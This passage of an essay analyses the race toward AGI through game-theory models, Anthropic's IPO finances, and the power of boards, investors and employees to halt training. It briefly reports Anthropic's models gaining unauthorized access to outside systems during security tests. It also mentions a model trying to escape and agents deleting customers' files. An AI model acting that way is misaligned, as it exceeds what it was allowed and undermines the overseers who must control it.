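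Tan therefore expects even a serious accident to change little unless it leads to new rules. An accident could make matters worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a company thinks its own AGI has an 85% chance of being aligned and its rival's has an 80% chance. Beating the rival then saves it an expected 250 in damage, more than the 100 it costs to deploy. The company would deploy even a commercially worthless AGI to get there first, and the more it feared catastrophe, the more reason it would have to do so. Tan calls this the "saviour premium".

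But the cancellation effect holds only when the alternative to deploying is being beaten. Take an AGI worth 1,000, in the middle of the suicide region. Deploying it first is worth $-300$ and being beaten is worth $-1{,}000$, but if both sides wait, each gets zero. Each side therefore prefers to wait if the other will wait and to deploy if the other is about to deploy, which makes the suicide region a Stag Hunt. Tan rules out the equilibrium in which both wait by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival's acceleration is a given.

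That assumption may be right, but it is about expectations and doesn't follow from the payoffs. Tan says voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But in a Stag Hunt, an agreement can work by changing what each side expects the other to do. Amodei's response to the Hugging Face attack fits a Stag Hunt fairly well, because he called on everyone to slow down but did little alone.

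Tan proposes changing the payoffs by making developers post a deposit before deploying, which they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate. With the values above, each deposit would have to be $10 trillion, twice the damage a catastrophe would do to one side. No company has that much money, though Tan argues that a smaller deposit would still help. The other remedy is to share the value of a successful AGI. If the loser received about 48% of it, the developers would be as cautious as a planner acting for both sides, but that would be an extraordinary concession for a company that expected to win.

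### When companies can respond to each other

In the models so far, each side makes one decision and cannot change it, but real companies can watch their rivals and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fraction $g$ of their top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that, a disaster occurs at some rate per year and ends both firms' profits.

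Racing makes a firm's profits grow at a rate $\alpha$ and shrinks its rival's at a lower rate $\beta$. If both firms race, their profits grow at $\alpha - \beta$, and if both keep pace with safety research, at $g(\alpha - \beta)$. Racing together therefore adds $(1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$ to their growth. If the risk of disaster is constant and greater than this, both prefer to keep pace with safety research, and the threat of a future race is enough to deter either from racing. If the risk exceeds $(1 - g)\alpha$, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium.

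With invented values of 40% for $\alpha$, 30% for $\beta$ and one half for $g$, the thresholds are 5% and 20% a year. Below 5%, the companies race, and between 5% and 20% they could settle into either racing or pacing. Above 20%, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, because danger comes only from the most advanced system and everyone is safer until the rival catches up. This makes appeals to a leading company more promising than they are in the Stag Hunt, where a company never gains by stopping alone. But the benefit of slowing down alone is brief if the companies are only a few months apart.

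Secrecy weakens the threat, because a firm that cheats unseen can build a lead before its rival reacts. With a discount rate of 20% and a risk of 6% a year, the firms can sustain pacing only if progress stays hidden for no more than about five months. At 10% a year, they could tolerate more than two years. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because their teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to a rival's next move, whereas these firms can punish a cheat.

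*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and that the danger ends only when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. The first to stop knows that its rival will notice and, no longer having to keep up, will want to stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes.

Stopping also depends on trust, but a little trust can be enough when the danger is extreme. In one example, disaster comes after an average of one year of further development, and detecting that a rival has stopped takes an average of two years. Both firms race until disaster if each puts the chance that its rival would ever stop below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop together or race forever. Above 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Faster detection makes a firm more willing to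 stop first, but also more tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

### What the disagreement is about

One source of disagreement is how much the winner takes. Tan assumes the loser gets nothing, and the suicide region would disappear if the two sides shared the prize equally. Today several companies sell frontier models, and a company a few months behind still has customers. But if recursive self-improvement turned a short lead into a permanent one, the winner might take nearly everything. Leaders who expect that will race harder now, even if they are wrong.

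Whether the danger is shared or separate also matters, as it did to Alphabet's board in the trainee's scenario. In the Stag Hunt above, only the first AGI can cause a catastrophe. If each developer's system instead has its own 20% chance of killing everyone, and the payoffs are the same, building when the rival also builds is worth $-32.4$, while pausing is still worth $-26$. Each developer should then pause whatever its rival does, and an accurate appeal could persuade a selfish leader to stop alone.

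Most of the models also assume that the players agree about the danger. Suppose one developer puts $p$ at 20% and the other at 5%. The second builds regardless of what the first does, and the first, knowing this, builds too, so the less worried developer decides the outcome for both. Similarly, in Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. An appeal to the leaders who already worry most, such as Amodei, could therefore persuade all of them without stopping the race.

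Finally, each company in these games is a single player with one set of preferences. But a real chief executive answers to investors, who may count a catastrophe only as the loss of their money. Investors who stand to gain nine times their stake or lose all of it have $W = 9D$, and would want the company to build alone at any risk of catastrophe below 90%.

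## What companies and their backers stand to gain

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares to the public, gives the clearest view of what a frontier company earns by racing. OpenAI is still private, and Altman has put off its listing until 2027. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026), and $16.956 billion in the third quarter alone (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

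### Customers and staff

Most of this money comes from businesses that pay for what they use. More than 1,900 customers each spent at least $1 million in the year to September, and about 250 spent at least $10 million, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). Usage-based sales made up 80% of first-half revenue, and many customers have made no long-term commitment, so they can switch almost at once if a rival releases a better model. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI "could be fleeting", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), which pointed to Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

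Switching models takes some effort because companies build software around a particular one. But nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three also compete with it for users.

Researchers who want to train frontier models need a company with enough chips, so a company that stopped buying chips would probably lose staff as well as customers. Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, or about $1.2 million a year per employee, even using the larger headcount of 5,300 at the end of September. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, as Dina reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). The value of the rest still depended on the share price, so employees who campaign for a halt may be putting their own savings at risk.

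### Bills that only growth can pay

Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, and expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing power. At its third-quarter rate, it would take 13 years to earn the first sum. One equipment lease costs $125.2 billion over five years. The company may have to pay for capacity it doesn't use, and missing some of these payments could put it in default on other agreements.

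The accounts already show how quickly computing costs can use up revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing power, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. (Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is much less alarming than it sounds. Accounting charges for the rising value of its convertible notes make up $72.4 billion of it.)

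These contracts make a later halt much more expensive. Stopping in 2023 would have disappointed some investors, but a chief executive who stops after signing leases like Anthropic's may also bankrupt the company, unless existing models earn enough to pay the rent.

Investors have paid for growth as well. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion shortly before its first confidential IPO filing in June (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). In November it sold shares at $83. They opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of about $1.7 trillion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth $1.77 trillion when it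 listed in June.

By a rough calculation, about four-fifths of Anthropic's $1.7 trillion value depends on revenue growth. At its third-quarter rate, revenue comes to about $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed there, a quarter of it became profit, and investors paid 20 times that profit, the company would be worth $340 billion.

Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to reach about $685 billion by 2030, nearly 150 times the 2025 figure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*. Goldman helped to sell the shares, so it had a reason to be optimistic. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Anthropic would probably tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion, above the $28.5 trillion SpaceX had claimed for its own, according to Dina (2026) in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*. Anthropic's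 figure is roughly the size of the US economy, and analysts called it as much marketing as math, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*.

An estimate like this counts everything customers might buy from Anthropic or any other company. Goldman's forecast for 2030 is only about 2% of it. Customers don't spend $30 trillion a year on software, so the figure makes sense only if AI does a large share of the work that people are now paid for. Keep the Future Human, which values AGI on that basis, adds that AI companies avoid talking publicly about replacing workers. They expect a business to pay far more to replace a worker than a worker would pay for a better tool. If investors are counting on those sales, a company that stopped short of AGI would give up the product that justified its share price.

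Martin thinks that any commercially harmful decision by the frontier companies would probably affect the whole US economy. He says spending on AI infrastructure and equipment may reach 2.5% of US economic output next year, or about $750 billion.

### What six weeks or six months would cost

The cost of Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining depends mainly on how fast its revenue would otherwise have grown. The profit margins Anthropic reported for the first two quarters imply revenue of about $4.6 billion in the first and $11.7 billion in the second. Third-quarter revenue was about 45% higher than that second-quarter figure. Goldman's forecast implies much slower growth from here, about 17% a quarter.

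Assume that revenue starts at $17 billion a quarter, that it stays flat for as long as the delay lasts, and that it then grows at the old rate. Assume also that no customers leave. If $g$ is growth per quarter, $k = \ln(1+g)$ and the delay lasts $d$ quarters, the revenue lost over the next year, in billions of dollars, is

$$17 \times \left(\frac{e^{4k} - e^{k(4-d)}}{k} - d\right).$$

| Growth per quarter | Year's revenue with no delay | Lost to a six-week delay | Lost to a six-month delay |
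|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | $95 billion | $6 billion | $21 billion |
| 45% | $156 billion | $24 billion | $72 billion |

Even the $6 billion is probably too high for the actual six-week delay. Anthropic can keep signing up customers for its existing models, and Amodei expects smaller-scale research to recover some of the lost time. Much of the revenue would just come later. Anthropic would still owe rent during the delay, about $2.9 billion for the six weeks if it pays for its $125.2 billion lease in equal installments. But it can use the equipment to serve customers in the meantime.

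The figures for a six-month delay could easily be too low because they leave out competition. A rival that was three months behind would end up three months ahead. If 25% of Anthropic's usage-based sales then moved to the rival, Anthropic would lose another $3.4 billion a quarter from its existing business. This loss grows faster than any other cost as a delay gets longer, and a rule that delayed every company would remove it.

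Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on November 30, after Amodei announced the six-week delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company was worth $1.7 trillion, so the rise added about $120 billion to its value, many times the revenue it could plausibly lose in six weeks. But traders may have been buying because of rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The safest conclusion is that investors considered a six-week delay unimportant, though they might react differently to a six-month one.

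### How markets took the September calls

Investors had reacted quite differently in September to calls for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei published his essay on Saturday, September 12, and Altman and Musk supported him over the weekend. On Monday an index of semiconductor companies fell 5.86% and Nvidia fell 3.36%, while the S&P 500 lost only 0.48%, according to the Korean news site iNews24. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% in Tokyo, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), which cited CNBC. Makers of electrical equipment for data centers fell too.

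Some of the fall had other causes. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% that day, oil prices rose, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates within the week. But those things affect most companies, and chipmakers' shares fell about twelve times as much as the S&P 500. Chip shares normally swing more than the market, but probably not that much more, so the calls for a slowdown most likely explain a good part of the gap.

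Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose on the same day. Roytburg (2026) explained in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that investors were starting to separate companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. This suggests that not everyone with money in AI wants the race to continue. A company that spends heavily only because its rivals do might be better off if they all spent less. Shareholders in the large cloud companies could therefore support a collective slowdown that would badly hurt Nvidia's shareholders.

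The fall in chip shares was also small for an industry whose largest customers had just asked to slow down. If a real slowdown would cut chipmakers' value by 40%, a 6% fall means that investors raised their estimate of its probability by only 15 percentage points. The 40% is a guess, but any large number leads to a similar conclusion, that investors mostly did not expect the leaders to do what they were asking for.

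### Losses that shareholders do not bear

Share prices are a poor guide to whether the race is worth its risks, because under limited liability shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much damage the company does. Any harm beyond that is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those who profit.

Suppose a new model would add $200 billion to Anthropic's value if it went well, but had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that wiped out the company and did $50 trillion in damage, half of what the world economy produces in a year. For shareholders, a 99% chance of gaining $200 billion is worth $198 billion, and a 1% chance of losing the company's $1.7 trillion value takes away $17 billion. That leaves them with an expected gain of $181 billion. But the expected damage to everyone, including shareholders, is $500 billion, so the world as a whole has an expected loss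 of about $300 billion. If the disaster happened, people other than the shareholders would bear $48.3 trillion of the damage.

In the game between two developers, building alone was worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe was below $W/(W + D)$, where $W$ was the gain and $D$ the loss. Here the threshold is 10.5% if $D$ is the value of the company, which is all that shareholders can lose, and 0.4% if $D$ is the full damage. If the chance of catastrophe is between these thresholds, a board that served only its shareholders would release a model that the world would be better off without. This can happen even if nobody on the board is misinformed or reckless, so warnings about the danger won't necessarily prevent it.

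Insurance is unlikely to close the gap. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a severe enough AI incident could cost more than the whole insurance industry can cover.

Investors who own shares across the whole market have more reason for caution. The US stock market is worth somewhat more than $75 trillion. A fund that owned 1% of every company in it would have about $17 billion in Anthropic and roughly $750 billion overall. If the disaster cut share prices by 20%, the fund would lose $150 billion, nearly nine times its stake in Anthropic. The fund should therefore want much more caution from Anthropic than a founder or early investor whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares would want.

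The risk of human extinction gives investors little financial reason to avoid AI shares, because extinction would make all investments equally worthless. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and can put $100 into either AI shares that will be worth $300 if humanity survives or bonds that will be worth $105. The risk lowers the expected value of the shares to $270 and of the bonds to $94.50, so the shares are still worth nearly three times as much. Selling the shares wouldn't make the investor any safer, since somebody else would buy them. An investor can therefore believe that AI may kill everyone and still consider AI shares the best investment financially, so a high share price doesn't show that investors think AI is safe.

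### Motives besides money

Profit explains the size of today's race much better than it explains why the race began. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, long before anyone knew how to make money from a language model. Keep the Future Human describes AI research before about 2020 as driven largely by curiosity, with a vague hope of new medicines and materials.

The essay's main explanation is power. It argues that each racer is "banking on being the best holder of that power", and that companies want to control who gets access to AGI and how people use it. This fits Musk's fear in 2016 that Hassabis could create a dictatorship, and the claim of many leaders that somebody less careful would otherwise take their place. But the evidence is mostly the leaders' own words, and a leader who wanted money would have good reason to talk about stewardship instead.

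Status is a simpler motive. The EleutherAI members who admitted to an unhealthy interest in impressive results worked for a nonprofit and had little to gain financially. Some people also believe, almost as an ideology, that building superintelligence is the next step for humanity and that delaying it is a moral failure. Anthropic expressed a trace of this view even in its prospectus, where it wrote of bringing forth "an age of miracles".

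Leaders may also hope to live much longer. Bostrom estimates that superintelligence could extend an ordinary life to about 1,400 years. To get those years, a person mainly has to avoid dying before superintelligence arrives or because of it. As a rough rule, a year's delay is worthwhile for them if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than their own chance of dying that year. The chance of dying within a year is about 0.3% for someone in their early forties, about the age of Altman and Amodei, and about 5% for someone aged 80. So a selfish leader in middle age should accept a pause that lowers the risk even a little, while an elderly investor might reasonably refuse it.

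Laws that take away profits would barely affect some of these motives. A halt that bound every company would also affect each motive differently. Status is relative, so if all the companies stopped together, each would keep its rank. People who want to control AGI could accept a common halt if they could verify it. But people who think delay is wrong would oppose a common halt as strongly as a halt by one company, even if they were guaranteed that rivals would stop too.

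### When caution pays

Companies do have some commercial reasons to be careful. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of around $1.7 billion each, so a safety failure that drove one of them away would noticeably reduce its revenue. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from it on subjects including product safety and security. The company also warned in its prospectus that employees might leave if they felt it was not living up to its values.

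So far, investors have worried less about AI safety than campaigners have. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day trading began, but investors still bought the shares.

Customers reward safety they can see. A business will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete its files, and will drop one that does. But it can't tell whether a supplier has lowered the chance of a global catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and it would get only a tiny part of the benefit if one did. Commercial pressure should therefore make AI more reliable in everyday use without doing much about the largest risks.

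Frontier companies have sometimes put revenue at risk for a principle. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Anthropic is still fighting the designation in court.

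Enforcing its rules also costs Anthropic money. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Based on third-quarter revenue, turning all of them away would cost up to $1.2 billion a quarter, but Anthropic would replace that in about three weeks if revenue kept growing as fast as it did over the summer.

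## Whether boards, investors and employees can hold a company back

A trust with no claim on Anthropic's profits chooses four of the company's seven directors. Those four could outvote the other three to cancel the training run planned for January, and they could dismiss Amodei if he refused. Whether they would use that power depends on their legal duties, and on whether employees would stay and investors would keep funding the company if they did so.

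### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors of an ordinary corporation owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means not putting their own interests first. Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, seldom overrule an honest and informed business decision. A board could therefore justify postponing a dangerous model by arguing that a disaster would ruin the company. Its legal position would be weaker if it said it was giving up profit for humanity's sake. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a case about the classified-ads site Craigslist, a Delaware judge held that directors of a for-profit company can't defend a policy that openly aims not to increase the company's value for shareholders.

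Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states its benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. Delaware law doesn't set how much weight each of the three interests gets. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, not members of the public, and they must own at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million of it if the company is listed and that is less. Courts will accept nearly any balance struck by informed directors with no conflict of interest. This legal form protects a board that chooses to slow down but doesn't require it to.

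OpenAI also has a nonprofit above its business, the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors owe their duties to the Foundation's mission and to the public. Delaware's attorney general represents humanity because it can't go to court itself, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorney general also insisted that directors of the business consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, rather than balance it against shareholders' financial interests.

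OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly. A director could easily argue that a pause serves either mission, but would struggle to argue that never building AGI does.

### Who holds the votes

Outside shareholders can't choose a majority of the board at any of these four companies.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Votes left to outsiders |
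|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit Foundation appoints all of them | None on appointments |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four; the founders have 50.1% of the vote for the other three | 49.9%, for three seats |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin have 52.7% of the votes | About 41%, after other insiders |
| Meta | Shareholders, but Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes | About 39% |

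Page, Brin and Zuckerberg own shares that carry ten votes each. In the trainee's scenario, the directors who had to decide whether to stop DeepMind would keep their seats only as long as Page and Brin wanted them there. At Meta, an appeal has to persuade only Zuckerberg, who is also the chief executive.

Anthropic's seven founders vote through a single share with no claim on profits. They could give away 98% of their stock and keep control, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If a majority of them can't agree on a vote, the share is voted the way public shareholders vote, so they could decide the outcome. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

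The founders' share doesn't let them elect the trust's four directors, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The trustees choose their own successors and receive advance notice of certain major decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust is equipped for good governance but not especially for AI safety. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees get a special class of stock that votes on a few limited matters. If he is right, the trust could stop a training run only if the founders or the employees chose not to overrule it.

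### The week OpenAI's board fired Altman

The best test of a board's power came in November 2023. OpenAI was then run by a six-member nonprofit board that didn't answer to shareholders, and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, couldn't tell it what to do (Confino, 2023). On November 17, four of the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them but giving few details. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman. He resigned the same day, as did Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher.

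Talks to bring Altman back failed over the weekend, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, though he had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. Altman was back by Wednesday, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

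Sutskever later testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft had no vote, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power, had a license to its technology and was offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. The directors had the legal authority to replace the chief executive, but if they had insisted on doing so, the company might have been left without staff.

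Staff may not always defeat a cautious board. The directors who dismissed Altman weren't trying to halt AI development. Helen Toner, one of the four, testified that their reasons were his honesty and candor and his resistance to oversight. Employees got almost no explanation, so they never had to weigh keeping their chief executive against a specific danger. A board that published evidence of a model trying to escape might keep more of its staff. But it would also be asking them to stop building AGI, which most of them had joined to do and which Altman's dismissal didn't prevent.

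The threat also worked because Microsoft could offer to continue the same research. If a halt bound every company, employees could still resign, but they couldn't continue the work elsewhere. A board that wants to stop is therefore in a much stronger position if rival companies have to stop too.

### What OpenAI changed afterward

The dispute set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California resisted, and the final version keeps the nonprofit in control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up its power to appoint directors. Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about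 OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold its entire financial stake.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters in development, which might extend to a training run, but the only power it states explicitly is the power to halt releases. If the committee used only that power, OpenAI could still use the withheld model to build the next one.

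By the autumn of 2026, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the board of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year. The exceptions were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September. Page Hedley, a former employee, argues in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that this overlap badly weakens the Foundation's power to hire and fire the business's directors, because the people using it would have to dismiss themselves.

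Another critic, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but he returned five days later. The present board would probably be slower to try. Musk asked a court to remove Altman from the board, but in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

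### Shareholder votes

Shareholders of listed companies can propose resolutions, though in the United States most are only advisory. In 2024, resolutions asking Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI won 37.5% and 43.3% of the vote. Resolutions about AI-generated misinformation won only about 17% at Alphabet and Meta that year. Founders' votes explain much of the difference. Zuckerberg controls 61% of Meta's votes, so 17% of the total is more than two-fifths of the votes he doesn't control.

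Alphabet's shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals in June 2026, including ones on the board's oversight of AI, misinformation and the use of data, according to Boardroom Alpha. All ten failed. A proposal to give every share an equal vote won about 31% of the votes, but by one estimate it won 96% of the votes that insiders didn't hold.

These resolutions were mostly requests for reports and oversight, which are a small burden on a company. A resolution for Alphabet to stop training frontier models would surely get less support, and it couldn't pass without the vote of Page or Brin. At Anthropic, the founders' single share would outvote all the public shareholders combined.

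### New money

An investor who is about to buy new shares has more influence than one who already owns some, because the company still needs the money. SoftBank made a $22.5 billion investment in OpenAI conditional on the company's restructuring, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The chipmaker AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as delivery and deployment of AMD's chips reached agreed milestones, according to Zinner. Both conditions made it easier for a company to grow. An investor could instead release money only after an outside safety inspection, but would have to compete with investors who set no conditions.

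Investors could also have hurt Anthropic more a year ago by refusing to invest. Its November offering and a private sale to seven technology companies raised about $117 billion after fees. About $71 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months from September 30, so at that rate the money would cover about 20 months of commitments, even without revenue. OpenAI is more exposed because it lost an estimated $9 billion in 2025 and has not gone public.

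### Divestment

Investors who sell existing shares take no money from the company, because somebody else buys the shares. The sale matters only if it lowers the share price enough to make future fundraising more expensive. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). When some investors refuse to own certain shares, the others have to hold more of them than they would like and demand a higher return for the extra risk.

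In a simplified version of that calculation, the shunned shares are as volatile as the whole market and make up a fraction $q$ of it. Let $M$ be the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, $\rho$ the correlation between the shunned shares and the rest, and $\theta$ the fraction of capital that refuses to own them. The return that the shunned companies must offer then rises by

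$$M \times q \times (1 - \rho^2) \times \frac{\theta}{1 - \theta}.$$

About 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose $M$ is 5% and $\rho$ is 0.8. If investors with a tenth of all capital sold their AI shares, AI companies would have to offer an extra 0.08 percentage points of return a year. If investors with half of all capital sold, they would have to offer an extra 0.72 points. Neither increase would stop a company that expected a new model to double its revenue.

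Using data on socially responsible investing, Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that it changes a company's cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. They estimate that socially responsible investors would need to control more than 84% of all investable wealth to raise that cost by one percentage point.

Stigma may have a bigger effect than their model allows. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in *The Price of Sin* (2009) that shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies returned about 0.26 percentage points a month more than similar shares, which suggests that capital cost these companies roughly 3 percentage points a year more. But some of that gap may compensate investors for the risk of lawsuits and new taxes, and the higher cost didn't stop tobacco companies from selling cigarettes.

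Shareholders can do more to change a company by voting than by selling their shares, where their votes count. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain that selling means giving up a good investment for almost no effect, so only people who care a great deal will do it. Shareholders who care only a little may still vote for restraint, because they lose money only if the vote passes and the company changes. In their model, a majority of slightly public-spirited shareholders can get a company to do what is best for society.

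Private pressure on managers often fails. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, in *Active Ownership* (2015), studied 2,152 attempts by one large investor to change American companies' environmental, social or governance practices. About 18% succeeded, and few of the 2,152 asked a company to give up its main product.

Selling shares barely affects a frontier company's cost of capital, and founders or a trust can outvote everyone else. The large diversified funds, which have the best financial reason to want caution, can therefore only try persuasion or lobby for a law.

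### Resignations and refusals

Employees can put pressure on a company without needing anyone's votes. OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision in five days, which no investor in a frontier company has come close to doing. People who know how to train a frontier model are also harder to replace than chips, which a company can simply order. Many people therefore see employees as the best hope for restraint.

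Employees have also made a company give up a project. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. But the contract was tiny by Google's standards, and the protesters knew exactly what they wanted Google to drop. Frontier training, by contrast, is the core of Anthropic's business, and most of its employees were hired to help with it.

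A single resignation, such as Jacob Coxon's, mainly informs the public. Employees could slow a company more by refusing to do certain work, particularly if the people who run pretraining refused together and stayed at the company. Managers might be able to replace one of them in a month, but they probably couldn't replace thirty people that quickly. The group would have to agree on what work to refuse and what would end the refusal, and its members would risk their jobs before knowing whether rivals' staff would do the same.

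### What the July 2026 statement asked for

The largest collective act by AI employees so far is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier companies. It warned that automated research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it, and asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that the world would need to control the speed of that research. It made no threats, didn't ask any company to slow down, and didn't say when anybody should use the tools.

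The statement addressed Washington because the signatories thought their employers couldn't slow down alone. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so. According to experts cited in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the companies wanted someone neutral to verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for a slowdown without waiting for the government.

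Signing the statement hardly meant defying management, since Amodei signed it, as did Pachocki and Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories kept their names off the public list, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on July 28. Some presumably worried about what colleagues or future employers would think.

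OpenAI and Anthropic together have nearly 10,000 employees, so even if all the signatories worked at those two companies, they would be about 12% of the staff. In 2023, over 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

### Shares and leverage

Money may explain part of that difference. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. They may also have been loyal to Altman or angry at the board. But for most of them, supporting Altman was also in their financial interest, whereas an employee who campaigns for a halt has to act against their own.

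Stock-based pay makes a successful campaign to halt AGI development cost an employee much more than resigning. An engineer might own $10 million in shares and be due to receive $3 million more if they stay. Quitting would cost them $3 million. Persuading the company to halt would cost them $10.4 million if the share price fell by four-fifths. An engineer who quits in protest also keeps the $10 million in shares, which will rise in value if the company carries on without them.

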